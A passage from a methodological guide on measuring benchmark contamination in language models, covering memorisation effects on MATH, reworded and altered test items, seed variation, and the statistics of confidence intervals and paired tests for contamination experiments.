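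The cause therefore remains unknown. Publishing the seen and unseen perplexities separately, along with the evaluation temperature and the origin of the seen SWAG items, would help identify it. Until then, the SWAG gap shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the results on the inserted items.

### Generated answers on MATH

A written solution has to remain correct over many tokens, so memorisation can affect it differently from a multiple-choice answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a version of Schaeffer and colleagues' MATH study, compares the models' loss on the reference solutions with the share of problems they solved.

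The researchers say they kept each model's total training text fixed at 20 tokens per parameter. But the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so the maximum of 3,162 copies would have exceeded the whole training budget of every model except the largest. Some combinations of model and number of copies therefore can't have been possible under the stated method. The copies also took up a larger share of the training text for smaller models, with 100 copies making up about 2% for the largest model and 21% for the smallest.

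The loss responded to far fewer copies of the test set than the scores did. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from the models trained without the test set that even unlimited computation would not bring the loss below 3.594. Nearly all the models trained with a single copy went below that value. The share of problems solved didn't jump until around 100 copies.

The early fall in loss may not have been memorisation of individual problems. MATH solutions look very different from ordinary web text, so a model could learn their notation and style from even one copy of 5,000 problems. Without held-out problems, the study can't separate this effect from memorisation.

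The sudden rise in scores can be explained by the models always writing their most probable next token (a temperature of 0) in the main tests. Training can make the memorised token steadily more probable without changing the output until that token becomes the most probable. Even then, one wrong token early in a solution can lead the model away from the memorised text.

When the model samples its tokens instead, length becomes critical. If each memorised token has a probability of 99%, the model has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution and a 2% chance of reproducing one of 400 tokens. Real probabilities change along the solution, because each further token gives the model more context to recognise. The researchers approximated the loss at token t as

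E + A t^(−b)

where E, A and b depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of reproducing a whole solution is the exponential of minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and b is at most 1, it still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and b is above 1, the model becomes certain fast enough for the chance to level off above zero, even for very long solutions. Length is not the only difference between solutions, however. Only 100 of the 5,000 reach 800 tokens, and those long solutions seem harder to memorise from the start.

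Scores changed little between temperatures of 0 and 0.56. At a temperature of 1, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of uncontaminated models. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same increase in temperature reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" that separates memorisation from real ability. Their experiment can't establish this, because the clean models solved almost none of the problems at any temperature. A model that can work out the answers also makes more mistakes at high temperature, because it samples less probable tokens. To test the idea, researchers would need clean models with reasonable scores, evaluated at the same temperatures.

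The scoring program also marked some correct answers wrong. It was part of EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used collection of tests. The harness removed the command that marks a final answer before passing the reference answer to a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal, but the checker needed this command to read some expressions. Schaeffer and colleagues discovered the error when the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%. After the correction, the solutions scored 100%.

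An error like this can shrink the seen-unseen gap even if it affects both sets equally. If the checker accepts only 70% of right answers, true scores of 80% on seen items and 40% on unseen ones appear as 56% and 28%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 28. A model that had memorised every seen item would score only 70% on them. Scoring the reference answers before the experiment is an easy way to catch such errors. The researcher should do this separately for the seen and unseen sets, because the error may depend on the form of the answer.

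### Reworded and altered items

A reworded item states the same problem, with the same answer, in different sentences. If exposure to the original item still improves performance on the reworded one, the model has retained more than the exact text. An altered item keeps the structure of the problem but changes the numbers, and usually the answer. If exposure improves performance on altered items too, the model has learned something about how to solve the problem, as can happen after training on semantic duplicates.

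In the MATH study, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems (2 in 5,000) and none of the altered ones at every level of contamination, including zero. With accuracy this low throughout, it couldn't reveal a small benefit of exposure. The loss on the reworded solutions would have been a more sensitive measure.

Reworded and altered items may also be harder or easier than the originals. If the researcher rewrites the unseen items in the same way, the change in their scores provides a baseline for this difference in difficulty, as in this invented example.

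| Accuracy (%) | Original | Reworded | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 80 | 68 | 52 |
| Unseen items | 50 | 49 | 42 |
| Seen-unseen gap | 30 | 19 | 10 |

Accuracy on the seen items falls by 28 points from the original to the altered versions. Accuracy on the unseen items also falls, by 8 points, because the new numbers make the problems harder, so 20 of the 28 points are linked to exposure. On the altered versions, accuracy is still 10 points higher for the seen items than for the unseen ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, this gap is a benefit of exposure that doesn't depend on the original numbers.

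*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) shows why such a baseline matters. The paper tested 25 models on 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems, with names and numbers changed, and found lower scores on the new versions. It concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. It also argued that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the larger falls on harder versions, stating that "the range of numbers does not increase significantly".

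Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the original problems. They modelled the log-odds of a correct answer with a separate baseline for each original problem and its versions, to allow for differences in difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant difference in performance between original and new versions. When the researchers also accounted for the size of the numbers in each problem, the difference was no longer significant in four of those eight.

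The retest shows that a lower score on altered items can partly reflect harder arithmetic. But it left out the harder versions, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove there is no difference, especially with only 100 original problems. Prompt format also mattered, as the difference in five of the eight models was not significant under any of four other formats.

Some altered problems are deliberately harder than the originals. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which leave the solution steps the same, from harder ones, which require more advanced skills. A lower score on the harder versions can reflect both memorisation of the originals and the greater difficulty of the new problems.

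Rewording usually changes difficulty less, but small differences in scores can still be due to chance. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared scores on its original problems with scores on versions reworded by GPT-4o. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the originals, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 models tested. With 12 independent tests and no true differences, there is a 46% chance that at least one result will look significant at the 5% level.

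The researcher should write the reworded and altered versions before training and keep them out of the training data. A clean model should answer every version of every item, which also shows whether rewriting changed the difficulty of the seen and unseen sets equally. For altered items, a useful measure is how often each model gives the original problem's answer. If the contaminated model does this much more often than the clean one, that is direct evidence of memorisation, which accuracy alone doesn't show because these answers are scored as ordinary mistakes.

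## How should seeds be run and their results reported?

Repeating each run with several seeds helps separate the effect of a setting from random variation between runs. This works best when researchers know what the seeds vary and reuse the same seeds at every setting. The choice of benchmark items also adds random variation, which more seeds barely reduce if every run uses the same few items.

### What a seed controls

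A training program draws random numbers for several purposes, and one seed may control all of them or only some.

| Random choice | What changes with the seed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting parameters of a model trained from scratch, or of layers added to an existing model |
| Data order | Which texts share a batch, and when each seen item appears |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the program switches off at each training step |
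| Sampling of answers | The tokens that the model writes at temperatures above zero |
| Item split | Which benchmark items are seen and which are unseen |

Runs that start from the same released checkpoint have the same initial weights, whatever the seed. The Memory Dial models apparently all had earlier training, and Zhang and Emami kept the seen items fixed, so their three seeds probably varied only dropout and the order and sampling of the training examples.

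A seed may also fail to reach part of the program. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, trained models that answer questions about images, using three seeds for their main comparison. The seeds changed the initial weights and dropout, but a configuration fault kept them from reaching the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs read the 665,000 training examples in the same order. Liu and Wu disclose the fault, publish the scores for each seed and call the standard deviation of those scores a lower bound. That is right on average, although one particular data order could produce more variation than usual. Logging the examples in the first few batches and comparing the logs between seeds would reveal such a fault within minutes.

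### How much do results vary between seeds?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of initial weights and data order separately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each kind of variation. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, so fixing the data order removes little of it, although five runs are too few to rank the three figures.

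Benchmark scores can vary much more visibly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 on BoolQ and 9 on FDA (a retrieval test). HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. Substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. These figures are ranges, which grow with the number of runs. For eight draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.85 standard deviations, so a range of 4 points suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

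Allen-Zhu compared architectures using one shared seed and reported each model's best score from two or three learning rates, which favours models given more attempts. If the learning rates were equally good, the best of two runs would on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. A seed study should report the mean of all its runs.

Variation from pretraining can also persist through fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and data order. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. But after fine-tuning on a new task about angles, the models' accuracy on city combinations absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%.

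They then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each. These seeds mattered much less than the pretraining seed for the best and worst models, but models near the threshold for generalising were more sensitive to them. Yang and Park also combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights or data order would do in other combinations, so it makes sense to vary both.

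This experiment measured generalisation in a synthetic setting, so the effect may be a different size for memorisation. But it shows that fine-tuning runs with different seeds can give very similar results that hold only for the checkpoint they started from. Researchers can test for this with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which has ten public versions pretrained with different seeds.

### Reusing the seeds across a sweep

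Suppose a researcher runs seeds 1 to 5 at every value of α. The researcher can then subtract the score at α = 0 from the score at α = 0.6 within each seed, which removes whatever that seed added to both. If the scores at settings A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If the scores at each of two settings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.71 points when the scores are uncorrelated and 0.2 points when their correlation is 0.92. Using different seeds at each setting would lose this reduction.

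Pairing helps only if the two scores rise and fall together across seeds. Liu and Wu ran two versions of their method with the same three seeds, so their published scores can be used to check this. On ScienceQA, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.15 points with pairing, compared with 0.25 if the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, pairing raises it from 0.77 to 1.08 points. Three seeds give only rough estimates, but using the same seed doesn't guarantee that the scores will rise or fall together.

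Paired runs can stop matching if a change of setting alters how many random numbers the program uses. For example, a clean run that never samples seen items could get different batches of ordinary text than its partner does. Using separate random number generators for the weights, ordinary text, seen items and dropout prevents this. The researcher should also decide on the paired analysis in advance, rather than choosing whichever analysis gives the narrower interval.

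Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether brief training on artificial sequences improves later pretraining. The runs with and without this phase began from the same random weights. They repeated one comparison with three seeds and ran every other configuration once. For the single runs, they call a gain stable if its average over checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation. Checkpoints from one run share their initial weights and most of their training, so this criterion measures fluctuation during a run and can't show whether a new run would reproduce the gain.

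Each seed should also use a new split of the items into seen and unseen, and keep that split at every setting. If every seed uses the same 50 seen items, any peculiarity of those items affects every result but adds nothing to the spread across seeds. With a new split for each seed, the spread includes the variation due to which items were drawn, while settings within a seed are still compared on the same items. Swapping the seen and unseen sets within each seed, as in the crossed design, makes the comparison even more precise.

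### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Let x₁ to x_k be the results from k seeds, where each result is a score, a difference or a slope, and let x̄ be their mean. The standard deviation

s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)]

estimates how much one run differs from another. More seeds make the estimate more accurate but don't make it systematically smaller. The standard error, s/√k, estimates how far the mean is likely to be from the average over all possible seeds, and it does shrink as k grows. A 95% confidence interval for that average is

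x̄ ± t × s/√k

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The procedure produces intervals that contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments, provided that the results are independent and roughly normal. The value of t is large for small k because the standard deviation is itself uncertain.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
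|---|---|---|
| 3 | x̄ ± 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | x̄ ± 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 8 | x̄ ± 0.84 s | 0.66 s to 2.0 s |
| 10 | x̄ ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | x̄ ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s |

With three seeds, an estimated standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the mean, relative to the estimated standard deviation.

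Many papers report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which readers can easily mistake for a 95% interval. With three seeds, that range would contain the true mean only 77% of the time. Zhang and Emami report their perplexity gap on SWAG this way, as 5.70 ± 0.98 at α = 0 and 3.40 ± 1.43 at α = 0.6. The 95% intervals are 3.3 to 8.1 and −0.2 to 7.0. The difference between the two α values might still be consistent across seeds, but the paper doesn't give results for individual seeds.

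A paper should state the number of seeds, k, and what the plus-or-minus figure means. It should also give the formula for the standard deviation, because some software divides by k instead of k − 1, which makes the result 18% smaller with three seeds.

### Uncertainty from the items

An accuracy also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model would answer a share p of all similar questions correctly, its accuracy on n random ones has a standard error of

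√[p(1 − p)/n]

At 63% accuracy, close to GPT-2 Small's score on ARC-Easy, the standard error of accuracy is 6.8 points for the 50 seen items and 1.6 points for the 950 unseen items. The standard error of the gap between the two sets is 7.0 points, nearly all of it from the seen items.

Comparing two settings is more precise than this because, as in the crossed design, the comparison depends only on items whose results changed. On 50 seen items, GPT-2 Small's ARC-Easy accuracy rose by about 10 points between α = 0 and α = 0.6, a net gain of five correct answers.

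How convincing this is depends on how many items changed each way. Let b be the number that went from wrong to right and c the smaller number that went from right to wrong. If the two models were equally likely to be right, each changed item would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, also known as the exact McNemar test, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

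p-value = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. All four cases in the table have a net change of five items.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |

Even in the most favourable case, with five improvements and no losses, the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six improvements and no losses would give 0.03. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, so a paper should also report the number of changes in each direction.

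The test checks only whether these two particular trained models would differ on other questions of the same kind. Two runs at the same setting could also pass it because one seed was luckier, so attributing the difference to the setting requires results from several seeds.

### Why more seeds don't cure a small item set

Answering 50 items in three seeds still gives a sample of 50 items, not 150 independent observations. Suppose that the same five items improve in every seed and none gets worse. Pooling the answers gives 15 improvements and no losses, with a p-value of 0.00006, even though only five different items improved. The repetition is good evidence that the setting affects those five items, but it adds little evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

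To see how the two kinds of uncertainty combine, suppose that the change in an item's score has three random parts. One part is common to all items in a seed, one belongs to the item in every seed, and the rest is specific to that item in that seed. If their standard deviations are σ_seed, σ_item and σ_rest, the average change over k seeds and the same n items has the variance

σ_seed²/k + σ_item²/n + σ_rest²/(kn)

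Adding seeds reduces the first and last terms but not σ_item²/n. If each seed has fresh items, that term becomes σ_item²/(kn), so adding seeds reduces it too.

The next table uses assumed values of 2 points for σ_seed and 30 points each for σ_item and σ_rest. With these values, roughly a fifth of the items change between right and wrong in any one seed.

| Seeds | Seen items per seed | Same items in every seed? | Standard error (points) |
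|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Yes | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50 | Yes | 4.5 |
| 100 | 50 | Yes | 4.3 |
| 3 | 50 | No | 3.7 |
| 10 | 50 | No | 2.0 |
| 3 | 400 | Yes | 2.1 |

With a fixed set of 50 items, even a hundred seeds lower the standard error by less than a point. Three seeds with 400 items lower it far more. However, adding seen items changes the training data. If each item keeps the same number of copies, eight times as many items take up eight times as much of the training text. The researcher should therefore choose the number of items before the sweep and keep it the same at every setting.

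### Analysing a sweep

A sweep over several values of α gives more information than its two ends. The simplest summary is a slope for each seed. If y(α) is the result at one setting, the slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ) y(α) / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average of the α values tested. For y, the researcher can use the seen-unseen gap, or the difference between the exposed model and its clean partner on the seen items. With the gap, the slope is a difference in differences per unit of α. With the clean model, it measures how quickly the effect of exposure grows.

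The seeds then give k slopes, and the t interval above applies to their mean. If each seed also has its own random split, the slopes vary with both the training run and the choice of items, so one interval covers both sources of variation. Splits from one benchmark may overlap, in which case the interval describes that benchmark's items rather than all questions of the same type.

When every seed uses the same items, the interval needs an extra step. One option, the two-way bootstrap, is to resample both seeds and items with replacement thousands of times, recompute the average slope each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each resampled item must keep all its answers together, across every setting and seed. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds, because with only three, one resample in nine repeats a single seed three times, and the interval tends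 to be too narrow. The variance formula above, with a t multiplier to account for the small number of seeds, is safer.

Different patterns of results can have the same slope. Over Memory Dial's six α values, a gap that grows steadily by 2 points per step gives a slope of 10 points. A gap that stays at zero until α = 0.8 and then jumps to 14 points at α = 1 gives the same slope. A plot should therefore show every result, with a thin line joining the points from each seed and a thicker one for the mean. This makes jumps, reversals and unusual seeds visible, and lets readers recover the paired differences.

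### Are 30 positive slopes 30 confirmations?

Memory Dial's 30 slopes have too much in common for their signs to be treated as independent coin tosses, so the probability that all 30 would be positive by chance can't be calculated as about one in a billion.

The six models answered questions from the same five benchmarks, and the description suggests that they shared the same 50 seen items in each. If wrong answers on those items happened to be unusually easy to correct through training, all six models would benefit. The five benchmarks probably also shared training runs, so an accident in one run could affect five slopes. Some of the models are related, since DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 and three of the others belong to the OPT family. An error in the scoring program could affect all the results.

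Counting larger units gives a more cautious answer. Six models that all have positive averages give a two-sided p-value of 0.03, five such benchmarks give 0.06, and three such model families would give 0.25. None of these p-values is exact, because the models share benchmarks and the benchmarks share models, but all are far larger than one in a billion.

Nine of the 30 slopes are weak evidence on their own because they are below 0.10, which means a net change of fewer than five items over the full range of α. The smallest, for TinyLLaMA on COPA, is 0.033, or fewer than two items.

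Pooling the benchmarks within a model is more informative because it brings in different items. GPT-2 Small's average slope of 0.119 corresponds to a net gain of about 30 items out of 250. Even if 45 items improved and 15 got worse, the exact paired test would give a p-value below 0.001, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The change on unseen items is also well measured, with 950 items per benchmark, and it averages only −0.14 points across the 30 combinations. The size of the effect on any one benchmark remains uncertain, as does how much it would vary with new seeds or checkpoints.

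The evidence that larger models respond more strongly is thinner. The average slopes are:

| Model | Average slope over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.097 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.119 |
| TinyLLaMA | 0.109 |
| OPT-250M | 0.173 |
| OPT-13B | 0.197 |
| OPT-27B | 0.206 |

TinyLLaMA has more parameters than OPT-250M but a much smaller slope, so the model family may matter more than size. Within the OPT family, the slope rises by 0.033 from the smallest model to the largest, or about eight items out of 250. The paper gives no intervals for the slopes. Publishing the slope for each seed would show whether the order of the three OPT models stays the same across seeds.

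### A worked results table

In this invented experiment, each of five seeds has a different fifth of a 1,000-item benchmark as its 200 seen items. At every α, the researcher trains an exposed model with the seen items and a clean model without them, using the same initial weights and order of ordinary text for both. Each entry is the exposed model's accuracy on the seen items minus the clean model's, in percentage points.

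| Seed | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | Slope per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 3.1 | 1.5 to 4.7 | 4.3 to 7.1 | 6.2 to 10.2 | 6.8 to 15.0 |

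The slope of 10.9 is per unit of α, but the sweep covers only 0.6. Over that range, the effect of exposure grows by about 6.5 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 9.0. The plot would also show a slight dip for seed 5 at α = 0.2, which can't be seen from the slope alone. A second table should give the changes on the unseen items, so that readers can subtract any spillover. The full set of answers should be in a public file with one row for each item, seed and setting.

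### Choosing the numbers of seeds and items

The choice starts from the precision that the claim needs. A researcher who wants to detect a 5-point change, for example, might aim for an interval of plus or minus 3 points. A pilot with a few seeds then gives a first estimate of the variation. If each seed has fresh items, the variance of one seed's result is approximately

σ_seed² + (σ_item² + σ_rest²)/n

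The variance of the item-level changes within a seed estimates σ_item² + σ_rest². Dividing this variance by n and subtracting the result from the variance between seeds gives an estimate of σ_seed². If this estimate is negative, the items alone can account for all the variation in the pilot, and adding more items is the obvious priority.

The table shows three ways to reach an interval of about ±3 points for a change between two settings, using the values assumed earlier. The last column assumes four settings and a clean partner for every exposed model.

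| Seen items per seed | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Seeds needed | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 20 | 160 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 8 | 64 |
| 450 | 2.8 | 6 | 48 |

At 450 items, items and seeds contribute equally to the variance. Above that number, each extra item reduces the variance less, and the money is better spent on more seeds. Below it, adding items is usually cheaper than adding runs, as long as the benchmark is big enough and the seen items remain a small part of the training data.

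The standard deviation from a small pilot may be far too low, so it is wise to plan for one at least 50% larger. The researcher should fix the number of seeds before the main experiment, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero would make a false positive more likely. If there is only enough computing time for three seeds at each value of α, it is often better to test fewer values with more seeds each.
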